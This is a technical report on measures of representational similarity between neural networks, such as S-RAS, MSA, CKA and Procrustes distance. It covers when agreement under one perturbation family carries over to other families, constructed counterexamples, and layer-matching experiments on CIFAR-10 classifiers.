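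Averaging first also helps because other images can fill in directions that are missing from one image's matrix. A layer with 10 units responds to at most 10 independent directions at any one image, so its metric has zero eigenvalues in any family with more than 10 dimensions. The spectral ratio requires metrics without zero eigenvalues. If only one network's metric has zero eigenvalues, the similarity is 0, and if neither network responds to some direction, λ is 0/0 there. This is rarely a problem on the two- and three-dimensional manifolds that Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino mostly use.

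### Coordinates and the choice of manifold

Averaging matrices over inputs assumes that the first direction at one input corresponds to the first direction at every other input, but there is sometimes more than one reasonable way to match directions across inputs. For example, inputs might be spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, each able to move a little in the plane. Network f has a squared sensitivity of 1.9 to movement away from the centre and 0.1 to movement around the circle, and network g has the reverse.

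If we describe the movements as horizontal and vertical, both averages are diag(1, 1) and S-RAS is 1, because each network is sensitive to horizontal movement at some inputs and to vertical movement at others. If we describe the same movements by radius and angle, the averages are diag(1.9, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 1.9), and S-RAS is 0.05. The MSA similarity is 0.05 in both descriptions. A smooth change of coordinates acts as an invertible linear map near any one input, so it doesn't change the generalised eigenvalues there. It also doesn't change the volume that each region contributes to the average.

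This invariance applies to different descriptions of one manifold, but the similarity can still differ between manifolds. Suppose that, for three inputs, one network has the metric diag(1, 1, 100) everywhere and another has diag(1, 1, 1). Their MSA similarity is 1 on the manifold where only the first two inputs vary, and 0.1 on the manifold where only the first and third vary. Changing coordinates on the first manifold cannot reveal the difference between the networks, because the third input is constant there. A manifold therefore restricts the evidence in the same way as the subspace P does in S-RAS.

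Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino's own experiments involve such choices. In one, recurrent networks had to remember two angles during a delay and then reproduce them. If the manifold consists of all pairs of angles, the comparison covers only how activity at a given moment depends on the angles. Adding time as a third coordinate means the comparison also covers how activity changes during the delay. In another experiment, they compared the layers of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on a two-dimensional surface of images. They made these images by encoding three photographs with an image autoencoder, blending the compressed codes, and decoding the blends. The similarity between two layers describes how they respond to changes along this surface, and could differ for a surface built from three other photographs.

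For brain recordings, the input manifold may not be known in advance. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino suggest first fitting a parametric model of it, which requires densely sampled data. CKA and Procrustes distance need no derivatives, so they can be computed from sparse samples.

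## When agreement under one family carries over to another

S-RAS and MSA each score two networks on one perturbation family and one set of inputs. What the score implies about a second family depends on how the two families are related. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani prove what S-RAS guarantees within a family, and note that agreement under one family need not imply agreement under another. Standard results about matrices settle most of the remaining cases. If we name no source for a derivation or example below, we worked it out for this report. The examples omit the small term that S-RAS adds to each operator, except where it matters.

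### Within one family

Take two networks with operators F₁ and F₂, neither of which has a zero eigenvalue, and let d be the affine-invariant distance between them. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani prove that for every table of weights C,

e⁻ᵈ · Tr(CF₂) ≤ Tr(CF₁) ≤ eᵈ · Tr(CF₂).

A single number therefore limits how far apart the two networks' average d′² can be on any test in the family, including tests that nobody has run. The proof is short:

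1. The solutions v₁, …, vₖ of F₁v = λF₂v form a basis, and we can choose them so that vᵢᵀF₂vⱼ is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise.
2. Write a change z as a₁v₁ + … + aₖvₖ. Then zᵀF₂z = a₁² + … + aₖ², and zᵀF₁z = λ₁a₁² + … + λₖaₖ². Averaging both over z gives Tr(CF₂) and Tr(CF₁), so their ratio is a weighted average of the λᵢ and lies between the smallest and the largest.
3. Because d² is the sum of the (log λᵢ)², no |log λᵢ| is greater than d. Every λᵢ therefore lies between e⁻ᵈ and eᵈ, and so does the ratio.

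For the toy networks, d is 3.11 and the bound is a factor of 22.4, but no test separates the networks by more than a factor of 9. The bound is loose because d adds up the disagreement in both directions, while a test can use only one direction at a time.

Replacing d with the largest |log λᵢ|, which is the operator-norm distance d∞, makes the bound tight. For the toy networks, d∞ is log 9. Step 2 shows that d∞ gives a valid bound, and no smaller value works because a test that uses only the vᵢ with the largest |log λᵢ| reaches the bound exactly. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani also prove this, and show that d lies between d∞ and √k · d∞.

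S-RAS divides d by √k before taking the exponential, so a score of S guarantees agreement only within a factor of (1/S)^√k. This factor grows quickly with the number of directions:

| S-RAS | 2 directions | 32 directions | 768 directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| 0.9 | 1.16 | 1.8 | 18.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 50 | 220 million |

Two networks reach these limits when they agree in every direction except one. A score of 0.9 over 768 directions is compatible with an 18.5-fold difference in a single direction, and ruling out even a twofold difference would take a score of 0.975. Reporting d∞ next to the score would show how large the worst disagreement is, with almost no extra computation, since computing S-RAS already produces every λᵢ.

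The spectral ratio used in MSA gives a different kind of guarantee. Let s be the similarity √(λmin/λmax) at one input, and let r be the ratio of the first network's squared response to a change u to its squared response to a change w of the same size. The second network's ratio for the same two changes lies between s²r and r/s². For the toy networks s is 1/9, so the two ratios can differ by at most a factor of 81. They reach this limit when u is the sum and w is the difference, where the ratio is 9 in the first network and 1/9 in the second. The guarantee covers only these ratios, not the overall strength of the responses.

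### From a family to a smaller one inside it

Someone who has compared two networks on orientation, spatial frequency and phase may want to know about orientation and phase alone. Let R be the matrix whose m columns pick out the directions to keep, so that each operator F becomes RᵀFR. For any weights C′ on these m directions,

Tr(C′ · RᵀFR) = Tr(RC′Rᵀ · F).

The right-hand side is the value of a test in the original family, with weights RC′Rᵀ. Removing directions therefore removes tests without adding any. Two networks that agree exactly on the original family also agree exactly on every part of it, and any factor that bounds their disagreement on the whole family also bounds it on each part. In their mouse analysis, Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani compute one 3-by-3 matrix for each recording and read off all seven combinations of the three grating variables from its rows and columns. Two recordings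 with identical matrices would therefore match under all seven.

It follows that d∞ cannot rise when directions are removed. This is a special case of a theorem that Lemmens and Nussbaum (2013) state for a much wider class of objects in *Birkhoff's version of Hilbert's metric and its applications in analysis*. For positive definite matrices, d∞ is what they call Thompson's metric. One matrix counts as at least as large as another if it gives at least as large a value of zᵀFz for every z. Any operation that preserves this ordering, and that doubles its output when its input doubles, never increases Thompson's metric. Restricting to fewer directions and averaging over inputs are both such operations. The theorem also covers Hilbert's metric, log(λmax/λmin). Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino point out that the spectral ratio is a rescaled version of Hilbert's metric, so the spectral ratio at a given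 input can't rise either when directions are removed.

The affine-invariant distance d needs a separate argument, which uses a classical result, Cauchy interlacing. *Geometric distance between positive definite matrices of different dimensions* (Lim, Sepulchre and Ye, 2018) restates it: if we delete k − m rows and the matching columns from a symmetric k-by-k matrix, the j-th smallest new eigenvalue lies between the j-th smallest and the (j + k − m)-th smallest of the originals. If we choose coordinates in which F₂ is the identity, this applies to the ratios λᵢ. We can then match each new ratio other than 1 to a different old ratio that is on the same side of 1 and at least as far from it, so the sum of squared logarithms can't grow.

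The S-RAS score can still fall when it is computed on fewer directions. Suppose two networks agree in 99 of 100 directions and differ by a factor of e², or about 7.4, in the last. Then d = 2 and the score is exp(−2/10), or about 0.82. On the last direction alone, d is still 2 but k = 1, so the score is exp(−2), or about 0.135. The guarantee is a factor of e² in both cases. In general, if the score over k directions is S, the score on m of them can be as low as S^√(k/m), so a score of 0.9 over 768 directions could be 0.48 on some set of 16.

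Agreement carries over less reliably when we compare shapes, because these comparisons divide each operator by its trace, and removing directions changes the trace. Only exact agreement in shape is sure to carry over. For example, two networks with shapes diag(0.01, 0.49, 0.5) and diag(0.02, 0.245, 0.735) have entries that differ by at most a factor of 2. If we drop the third direction and divide by the new traces, the shapes become diag(0.02, 0.98) and about diag(0.075, 0.925), and the first entries differ by a factor of 3.8.

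The term that S-RAS adds to each operator causes a similar problem, since its size depends on the average sensitivity over the family. Let the operators be diag(1, 10⁻⁶) and diag(1, 10⁻⁵), with ε = 10⁻⁴. The added term is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, much larger than either small entry. After the addition, the small entries differ by a factor of only 1.18, and the score is 0.89. On the second direction alone, the added term is only a ten-thousandth of each entry, so the entries still differ by a factor of ten and the score is 0.10. Inheritance would be exact if researchers added the term once, to the full operator, before removing directions. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani remove directions first, but the order matters little unless the networks respond far less to some directions than to others.

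### To directions outside the family

Agreement on a family of perturbations implies nothing about directions outside it. Two networks with the operators diag(1, 1, 100) and diag(1, 1, 0.01) agree perfectly on every test that changes only the first two coordinates, but their squared sensitivities to the third differ by a factor of 10,000. Over all three coordinates, their S-RAS is about 0.005.

Any positive semidefinite matrix F, meaning one for which zᵀFz is never negative, is the pullback metric of some network, because the linear network f(x) = F^½x has the Jacobian F^½ at every input. So for any two networks, we can build another pair that has the same sensitivities on the tested directions and any sensitivities we like elsewhere. An inference from tested to untested directions therefore needs evidence other than the score, such as experience with networks of the same design and training.

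The two networks can respond differently even to a new change close to the tested ones. In the example, tilting a change only 6 degrees out of the plane of the first two coordinates makes the squared response about 2.1 times as large in the first network as in the second.

Lim and colleagues define a distance between positive definite matrices of different sizes, which could be used to compare a network measured in two directions with another measured in three. This distance does not use the extra measurements, because it depends on the larger matrix only through the block for the shared directions. It is also one-sided, in that it is zero whenever the network measured in fewer directions is at least as sensitive as the other in every direction they share.

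### From two families to their combination

Two networks can agree on each of two families but disagree when changes from both occur together, as the toy networks do when both inputs rise. In a more extreme pair, one network's operator has rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), and the other's has rows (1, −0.9) and (−0.9, 1). S-RAS is 1 on each axis. If both coordinates rise by the same amount, the squared responses are in the ratio 3.8 to 0.2, or 19 to 1, and the joint S-RAS is 1/19, about 0.05.

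At a single input, the off-diagonal entry is the dot product of the network's responses to the two changes. The two changes push the activity in nearly the same direction in the first network, but nearly cancel when combined in the second. Testing one axis at a time measures the lengths of the two responses but not the angle between them.

The lengths still restrict what can happen. If the squared responses to a change u from one family and a change w from the other are a and b, the squared response to u + w lies between (√a − √b)² and (√a + √b)². To extend this to whole families and to averages over inputs, write the joint operator in blocks, with A for the first family, B for the second and X for the cross terms. *Positivity of 2×2 block matrices of operators* (2019) gives a proof that the joint matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when

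(uᵀXw)² ≤ (uᵀAu)(wᵀBw) for every u and w.

Equivalently, X = A^½KB^½ for some matrix K that lengthens no vector, a condition that *Positivity of 2×2 block matrices of operators* credits to T. Ando. K behaves like a correlation coefficient, and in the example it is 0.9 for one network and −0.9 for the other. Comparing the networks on each family separately determines A and B but puts no further constraint on K.

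How much this matters depends on how unequal the two responses are. When a = b = 1, the squared response to u + w can be anything from 0 to 4. When a = 100 and b = 1, it lies between 81 and 121, so the squared responses of two networks that agree on both families can differ by a factor of at most 1.5. But the same two networks might differ by an unlimited factor on u + 10w, where the two parts produce equally strong responses and the range is 0 to 400. Adding a family is safe only if neither network responds to it, because the inequality forces X to be zero when B = 0.

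Some tests do not depend on X. If each trial uses a change from only one family, such as a deformation or a colour shift but never both, then C has no entries linking the families, and Tr(CF) is the sum of the two separate task values. The same holds when every trial includes both changes but they are uncorrelated, for example because the sign of one is random. For these tests, agreement on each family carries over to the combination, within the larger of the two factors.

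Other tests require measuring the cross terms. Two families of 32 directions each require 528 tests, and combining them requires 1,024 more. Combining directions two at a time is enough, because each entry of an operator involves at most two directions. If two mouse recordings agreed exactly on each pair of the three grating variables, they would agree exactly on all three together.

Unlike exact agreement, near agreement on every pair of coordinates does not guarantee near agreement on all coordinates jointly. Suppose two 3-by-3 operators have 1s on the diagonal, and every off-diagonal entry is −0.49 in one and −0.4 in the other. On any pair of coordinates, their squared sensitivities differ by at most 18% and S-RAS is 0.88. But when all three coordinates rise by the same amount, the squared sensitivities per unit of squared change are 0.02 and 0.2, a tenfold difference, and the joint S-RAS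 is 0.26. This happens because three responses can nearly cancel even when no two of them do, so a small difference on each pair becomes a large relative difference in what remains.

### To other inputs

Changing the images can remove agreement even when the directions stay the same. In the earlier example, one network has the metric diag(1.9, 0.1) on the first kind of image and diag(0.1, 1.9) on the second, and the other network has the reverse. S-RAS is 1 when both kinds of image are equally common. If 60% of the images are of the first kind, the average metrics become diag(1.18, 0.82) and diag(0.82, 1.18), and the score falls to 0.69. At 75% it is 0.38, and with only the first kind it is 0.05.

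Agreement at each input is much more robust. If the two networks' sensitivities differ by at most a factor of c in every direction at every input, averaging over any mixture of inputs preserves that bound, because averaging is one of the operations covered by Lemmens and Nussbaum's theorem. The factor has to bound absolute sensitivities, since a spectral-ratio distance of zero at every input doesn't guarantee agreement after averaging, as the earlier example of metrics ten times larger on opposite images showed.

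MSA averages distances over inputs, so two networks with an average distance of 0.1 could still disagree completely on a tenth of the inputs. On a dataset made up of only that tenth, their average distance would be 1. If a change of dataset no more than doubles any input's weight, it can't more than double the average distance. Two large enough samples of images from the same distribution will give nearly the same average.

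*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared models on several datasets with linear CKA, an activation-based score, and found that the similarities did not transfer uniformly from one dataset to another. They were more consistent for a group of self-supervised models, which learn without human labels. This is only indirect evidence about S-RAS or MSA, because CKA doesn't measure sensitivity to small changes. But both of those scores also average over a dataset, and neither has built-in protection against the same problem.

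### When agreement holds under every family

One relationship between two networks is strong enough to guarantee agreement under every family. Suppose that near each input xᵢ,

g(x) = Qᵢ f(x) + cᵢ,

where Qᵢ is a rotation (or reflection) of activity space and cᵢ is a constant pattern of activity. Both may differ from one input to the next, as long as they don't vary in the immediate neighbourhood of any one input. The constant disappears on differentiation, so J_g = QᵢJ_f, and because QᵢᵀQᵢ is the identity,

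J_gᵀJ_g = J_fᵀQᵢᵀQᵢJ_f = J_fᵀJ_f.

The two pullback metrics are identical at every such input. They remain identical regardless of which coordinates, directions and weights a researcher chooses or how the researcher averages over these inputs. Published proofs cover each half of the condition. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino prove that rotations leave the metric unchanged, and Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani prove the same for locally constant shifts. They warn that a shift that varies smoothly with the input can change the metric.

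With noise, the networks' covariances have to match as well, in the sense that Σ_g = QᵢΣ_fQᵢᵀ. The Fisher matrix of g is then

J_fᵀQᵢᵀ(QᵢΣ_f⁻¹Qᵢᵀ)QᵢJ_f = J_fᵀΣ_f⁻¹J_f,

which is the Fisher matrix of f. Independent noise of equal variance meets this requirement for any rotation. Other noise may not. The first toy network, with a noise variance of 9 in the sum of its outputs and 1 in their difference, has the identity matrix as its operator. If we rotate its activity by a quarter turn and leave the noise as it was, the operator becomes diag(9, 1/9). The two versions score only 0.11 against each other, although nothing about f has changed except the orientation of its activity.

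The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The flat and rolled-up sheets that Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino compare have the same pullback metric, but the rolled sheet is curved, so no single rotation and constant turn one map into the other near any point. Instead, the maps' Jacobians differ by a rotation at each point, and this rotation changes steadily along the direction of rolling. For two networks with the same number of units and unit noise, agreement under every family and every mixture of inputs requires exactly this weaker relationship, because JᵀJ determines J up to a rotation.

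Separately trained networks are unlikely to satisfy any of these conditions exactly, so the guarantee is useful in practice only if it tolerates some error. Suppose that J_g = QJ_f + E, where E is an error matrix. An inequality that Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino use to analyse estimation errors implies that if E never moves the response to a unit change by more than 5% of f's weakest response to such a change, the two networks' response lengths agree within 5% in every direction. Their squared responses then agree within about 10% under every family. However, a ResNet-50's last layer before classification does not respond to changes in most directions in pixel space, so its weakest response over all pixel changes is zero and the inequality allows no error. The inequality is useful only for a family that leaves out those directions.

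## What matching activations leave undetermined

Two networks can have identical activity on every input in a dataset but quite different derivatives there, so matching activations don't imply matching sensitivities. Matching sensitivities don't imply matching activations either, because adding a constant to a network's activity around each input doesn't change sensitivity scores, even if the constant differs from one input to the next. Constants that differ can move groups of activity patterns far apart and change an activation-based score.

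### Identical activations, different slopes

The networks f(x) = x and g(x) = x − sin(2πx)/(2π) each have one input and one output. On a dataset of whole numbers, their outputs are identical because the sine is zero at every whole number, so CKA is 1 and the Procrustes distance is 0. But the slope of f is 1 everywhere, while the slope of g is 1 − cos(2πx), which is 0 at every whole number. A small change to any input in the dataset therefore changes the output of f by the same amount and has no first-order effect on the output of g.

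Adding the half-integers to the dataset would not reveal the difference, because the outputs match there too, although the slope of g is 2 at those points. The input x = 0.25 would reveal it, since f gives 0.25 and g gives 0.09. However, a function that oscillates faster, x − sin(2πNx)/(2πN), never differs from x by more than 1/(2πN), and its slope still ranges between 0 and 2. With a large N, the two networks' activations are almost the same at every input.

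Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino prove a stronger version in two dimensions. They add ripples to a flat sheet and shrink the ripples' height towards zero, while shrinking their wavelength even faster in one of the two directions. The Procrustes distance from the flat sheet goes to 0, which means perfect agreement, but the MSA similarity also goes to 0, which means no agreement.

Activations do constrain slopes if we also know how quickly the networks' slopes can change. If two such functions differ by at most δ at every input, and the slope of their difference changes at a rate of at most M, their slopes differ by at most √(2δM). For f and g this limit is 1.4, and the largest actual difference is 1. However, a table of activations doesn't provide M, and it shows the difference between the functions only at the sampled inputs.

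### Shifting part of a dataset

Activations can also change while the Jacobians stay the same. Adding one constant pattern to a network's activity for some inputs but not others has this effect, provided that each shifted input's close neighbours shift with it. The Jacobian at every input in the dataset is then unchanged, and so is S-RAS.

CKA can fall a long way. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, derived the value that linear CKA between the original and shifted activity approaches as the shift grows:

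ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖m‖²/s · √D.

Here ρ is the fraction of inputs that are not shifted, m is their average activity, and s is the average squared length of all the original activity patterns, after centring. D is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances along the principal components, and it estimates how many directions the activity effectively varies in. The formula has this form because a very large shift outweighs everything else in the second network's table of similarities between inputs. The table then depends only on which group each input belongs to, and CKA measures how well that grouping reproduces the original table.

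Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 points from each of two 1,000-dimensional unit cubes with centres 1.1 apart, then moved one set of points in a random direction. CKA quickly fell below 0.2, and their formula gives a limit of about 0.11. They then shifted some of a nine-layer classifier's activity on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images in a direction that crossed no class boundary. CKA fell almost to 0, although one linear classifier could still sort both the original and shifted activity with more than 90% accuracy. Moving the activity for a single image far enough also lowered CKA drastically.

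They could also train a network to have almost any pattern of CKA scores between its layers. The original network was 85.9% accurate. A version trained to make its first and last layers look alike was 85.4% accurate, and versions whose heatmaps of layer similarity resembled a Christmas tree, a goblin and other pictures were between 85.3% and 85.7% accurate. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* had reported a milder effect a year earlier, in 2021. A linear layer inserted into a trained network, and trained to lower CKA, brought the score below 0.7 with almost no change in accuracy, whereas separately trained ResNets averaged 0.92. Unlike a shift, a linear layer usually changes the Jacobian too, so a sensitivity score would probably have fallen as well.

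Davari and colleagues say they don't mean to discredit CKA, and that many applications may never encounter some of these transformations. It's also debatable whether the shift is harmless. The gap between the two cubes is 0.1 wide, so a continuous network that moved one cube by 10 units and left the other in place would need an average slope of 100 across the gap. Its Jacobian would be unchanged at every sampled point but very large in the gap, where there are no samples. If the activity has independent noise of variance 1, the shift also raises d′ between the cubes' centres from 1.1 to about 10, so anything that reads the noisy activity can tell the two groups apart much more easily.

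### The tasks behind an activation-based score

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) show in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that CKA implicitly measures how well two networks' best linear readouts agree, averaged over many possible readout tasks.

1. Give each of the n inputs a target value, and collect the targets in a vector z. A linear readout of the first network's table X is Xw, where w is a list of weights.
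2. Choose w to maximise zᵀXw/n − (b/2)‖w‖², which rewards readouts that match the target and penalises large weights. The best choice is w = Xᵀz/(bn), so the readout is XXᵀz/(bn).
3. Do the same for the second network's table Y. The dot product of the two readouts is zᵀXXᵀYYᵀz/(bn)².
4. Average over random targets that are uncorrelated across inputs and have variance 1, so that E[zzᵀ] is the identity. The result is ‖YᵀX‖²/(bn)².

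Dividing by the geometric mean of each network's agreement with itself gives the formula for linear CKA. Penalising the size of the readout's output, rather than its weights, gives a score from canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which is unchanged by any invertible linear transformation of the activity.

The matrix E[zzᵀ] plays the same role here as the weights C in a perturbation family. But these tasks are global, because they assign targets to whole inputs rather than to small changes in them. Setting E[zzᵀ] to the identity gives equal weight to every way of labelling the dataset, including labellings that give two nearly identical photographs unrelated targets. A researcher who cares only about telling animals from vehicles could use that distinction as the only target.

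An average over so many tasks can hide a complete failure on one of them. Suppose two networks each have ten uncorrelated, equally variable units, nine of which are the same in both. Linear CKA is 0.9, but if the target is the first network's tenth unit, it can be read out perfectly from the first network and not at all from the second. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) found a similar gap in practice when it tested four methods for erasing a concept from a network's activity. It used Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background is often a misleading clue to the type of bird. CKA with the original activity stayed between 85% and 86%, while accuracy on the group of images with the lowest accuracy was only 14% to 28%. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) accordingly uses linear CKA to describe global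 geometry and not as a proxy for task equivalence.

CKA can also be low when both networks contain the same information. In a layer of 100 uncorrelated, equally variable units, replacing one unit with thousands of copies of itself lowers CKA with the original layer to about 0.1. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplication alone can bring CKA arbitrarily close to zero. Duplication can also affect sensitivity scores, because each copy adds to the pullback metric.

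Harvey and colleagues find that Procrustes distance is stricter than average agreement between readouts. When activity is scaled so that each network's table of similarities has a trace of 1, the squared Procrustes distance is at most 2. If the squared Procrustes distance is 0.01, the average squared distance between readouts is at most 0.02. But if the average squared distance between readouts is 0.01, the squared Procrustes distance is at most 0.14 when the two tables differ along about 2 directions, and at most 1 when they differ along 100.

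On the whole numbers, f and g have identical tables, so their readouts agree for every target, but this does not constrain their slopes. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani argue more generally that agreement between global readouts does not determine how a system uses local evidence. The limitation also applies to broad claims of convergence, such as the Platonic representation hypothesis, to the extent that their evidence consists of activation-based scores. That hypothesis proposes that large models are approaching one shared representation of the world.

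### Flat and rolled sheets

The flat and rolled-up sheets make the gap in the other direction as large as we like. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino take a square of inputs, with x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1, and compare two maps:

flat: (kπx₁, x₂, 0)  rolled: (cos kπx₁, sin kπx₁, x₂).

The first map stretches the square into a long strip, and the second wraps the same strip k times around a cylinder. Both have the pullback metric diag(k²π², 1) at every input. After the best rotation and rescaling, their Procrustes distance is √(1 − 4/(k²π² + 1)), where 0 means a perfect match and 1 means no match. The table also gives linear CKA for inputs spread evenly over the square.

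| Turns around the cylinder | MSA similarity and S-RAS | Scaled Procrustes distance | Linear CKA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.004 |

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino argue that distances along the sheet are more informative about a network's computation than the sheet's position in activity space. Whether they are depends on what later layers do with the activity. On the cylinder, two inputs exactly one turn apart produce the same activity, so no later layer can distinguish them, whereas on the flat strip they are far apart. A Swiss roll avoids the overlap, but a linear readout still can't unroll it. Equal sensitivities mean that the two maps separate neighbouring inputs equally well, but don't determine whether they separate distant ones.

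### Rich and lazy networks

These examples were built to make the scores disagree, but Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino also found a large gap between ordinarily trained networks. A network that starts with small random weights tends to learn features suited to its task (rich learning). A network that starts with large random weights can solve the task while its hidden layer stays close to its starting state (lazy learning).

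The task was to say which sector of a circle a point lay in. Each network received the point's two coordinates, spread across 100 input units, and had one hidden layer of 500 units. The starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.1 in the rich networks and 10 in the lazy ones, and training lasted 300 steps. Procrustes similarity between rich and lazy hidden layers was nearly perfect, but their MSA similarity was low compared with that between networks of the same kind trained from different random seeds. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino show these similarities in a chart without giving the values.

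Most of the difference came from inputs near the boundaries between sectors, where the rich networks had learned to stretch the sheet, pushing points towards the centres of their classes. The lazy networks mostly kept the local geometry from their random starting weights, so they also differed from one seed to another. MSA therefore detected an effect of training, along with some differences caused by random initialisation.

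In a further comparison, Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino varied the learning regime, the number of classes and the seed. Three activation-based measures, Procrustes, RSA and a nonlinear version of CKA, ranked the pairs of networks in exactly the same order as MSA, but with much smaller differences between rich and lazy networks. A researcher who looked only at the near-perfect score would probably conclude that the two kinds of network were the same, but might not after comparing it with the scores for different seeds.

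### Symmetries among the stimuli

Activation-based scores sometimes differ because of a choice that makes no difference to the task. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, consider four neurons whose preferred directions are spaced 90° apart around a circle. Each neuron's response falls as a cosine, from 1 at its preferred direction to 0 at 90° away. Rotating all four preferred directions by the same angle φ gives an equally good code for any task that treats all directions alike.

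Suppose the test stimuli are at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. With φ = 0, each stimulus activates one neuron, and no two activity patterns overlap. With φ = 45°, each stimulus activates two neurons equally, and patterns for neighbouring stimuli have a similarity of 0.5. Linear CKA between the two codes on these stimuli is only 0.82. But a small change in direction produces the same squared change in response in both codes, because away from the points where a neuron switches on or off, two neurons are active with responses cos a and sin a, and their squared slopes add up to 1.

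Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found the same effect in 1,000 small networks trained to reproduce rotated copies of one handwritten character. Training led the networks to different values of φ, and CKA between two networks fell as the difference in φ grew, with a correlation of −0.91. The error in reproducing the images did not clearly depend on φ.

The effect shrinks when many broadly tuned neurons cover the circle. If each neuron responds to half of the circle, rotating the code can change the normalised similarity of two stimuli by up to 0.5 with 4 neurons, but by only 0.004 with 40. Training can make the effect large again, though. In one simulation, it aligned 15 neurons into just four directions. The difference between codes also becomes relevant if the task singles out particular directions, such as horizontal and vertical.

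Sensitivity scores handle this symmetry well only sometimes. If the inputs are spread evenly around the circle and the perturbation is a change of angle, rotating the code doesn't change the average sensitivity, so S-RAS is unaffected. MSA compares the networks at each input, and on a manifold with a second dimension, rotating one code can pair inputs with different local geometry. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth suggest that pullback metrics might solve the problem, but note that they require complete knowledge of the stimulus distribution.

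### When activations are the better evidence

Many questions depend on whether the next layer or brain area could extract the same information from two populations of neurons. Linear readouts are a standard simplified model of this extraction, and the readout result gives CKA and related measures a definite interpretation under that model. Derivatives don't determine whether the same information can be extracted, as the cylinder example shows.

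Activation-based scores also work on recordings that are too sparse for MSA, and their lack of derivatives does not always make them less accurate. For example, linear CKA is slightly better than S-RAS at matching corresponding layers of separately trained networks.

With enough data, an activation-based score can become sensitive to local geometry. One version of CKA uses a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which counts two inputs as similar only if their activity patterns are close. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino prove that, as the kernel narrows and the inputs become denser, this score comes to depend only on the two pullback metrics. Consistent with this, Davari and colleagues found that moving one of the two cubes had no effect on CKA with their narrowest kernel.

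Even in this limit, the score combines gain and shape in a way that can be hard to interpret. A network whose metric is the identity everywhere has a narrow-kernel score of 0.6 with a network whose metric is diag(9, 9), which differs only in gain. It has the same score with a network whose metric is diag(9, 1/9), which stretches one direction and compresses the other. The MSA similarity is 1 for the first pair and 0.11 for the second. The limit also requires many inputs close to one another, and a researcher with such data could estimate the derivatives directly.

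## Experiments that change the family and keep the score

Experiments that keep the score fixed and change only the perturbation family show how much the family matters in practice. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani report two, one on small image classifiers and one on recordings from mouse visual cortex. In both, they use S-RAS to search for the counterpart of a layer or a recording, and count how often the best match is correct.

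### Matching layers across networks

The layer test comes from Kornblith and colleagues, who call it a sanity check. If two networks differ only in their random starting weights, each layer of one should resemble the same layer of the other more than any other layer. In their ten networks, linear CKA identified the matching layer 99.3% of the time.

Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani trained ten small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and compared eight layers from each network across all 45 pairs, using the same 1,024 images. For each layer, they searched for the most similar layer in the other network. A random guess would be right in 12.5% of these 720 searches.

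A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour channels, which gives 3,072 coordinates. One kind of family consisted of random perpendicular directions in this space, and the other consisted of the images' leading principal components. Each larger family contained the smaller ones of its kind. The table gives the percentage of correct matches, with random directions before the slash and principal components after it. No standard error is above 2.1 points.

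| Method | 16 directions | 32 | 64 | 128 | Largest family |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S-RAS | 71.7 / 77.5 | 72.6 / 78.8 | 74.9 / 79.6 | 76.5 / 81.5 | 85.1 / 93.8 (768) |
| S-RAS, shape only | 49.2 / 57.1 | 53.1 / 62.8 | 54.0 / 65.0 | 54.2 / 67.4 | 55.7 / 78.1 (768) |
| Image by image, affine-invariant distance | 73.8 / 83.2 | 73.5 / 82.5 | 60.4 / 75.8 | 50.4 / 56.9 | 45.6 / 46.3 (256) |
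| Image by image, spectral ratio (reduced MSA) | 15.3 / 39.9 | 13.8 / 35.0 | 14.3 / 32.5 | 14.0 / 31.5 | 14.2 / 29.2 (256) |

With S-RAS, the principal components did better than the random directions at every size, by 4.7 to 8.7 points. The networks, images and score were the same, so the gap comes from the family. However, all the random families come from a single random draw, and the standard errors don't include variation in accuracy between draws. They may also be too small because each network appears in nine of the 45 pairs.

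Linear CKA was right in 94.4% of searches, or about 680, compared with 675 for the best S-RAS result. RBF CKA reached 94.0% and Procrustes distance 66.0%. CCA scored exactly 12.5%, with a standard error of zero. This is probably because CCA is invariant to every invertible linear transformation, so all layers with at least as many independent units as there are images get the same value. If all eight layers tie and the software always picks the first, it will be right exactly one time in eight.

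A score's rank in this test also depends on the type of network. When Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on Transformers, whose layers all have the same width, every score did much better than chance and a version of CCA was among the best. Klabunde and colleagues reviewed several layer-matching studies and found that no score was consistently best.

### What makes a layer recognisable

Much of the accuracy in telling layers apart comes from gain, the total size of a layer's response. When Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani compared shape alone, accuracy fell from 85.1% to 55.7% with 768 random directions and from 93.8% to 78.1% with 768 principal components. Even a small random family can estimate gain, because the average squared response over 16 random directions is an unbiased estimate of the average over all 3,072. This may be why 16 random directions give 71.7% accuracy.

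A correct match is weaker evidence than it seems, because two layers can match when small changes produce responses of about the same total size in both, even if the changes that matter most to one matter little to the other. The networks also share a design, which fixes how many pixels can influence each unit in a given layer. Testing untrained networks would show how much of the accuracy comes from this design rather than from learning, but Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani don't report this test.

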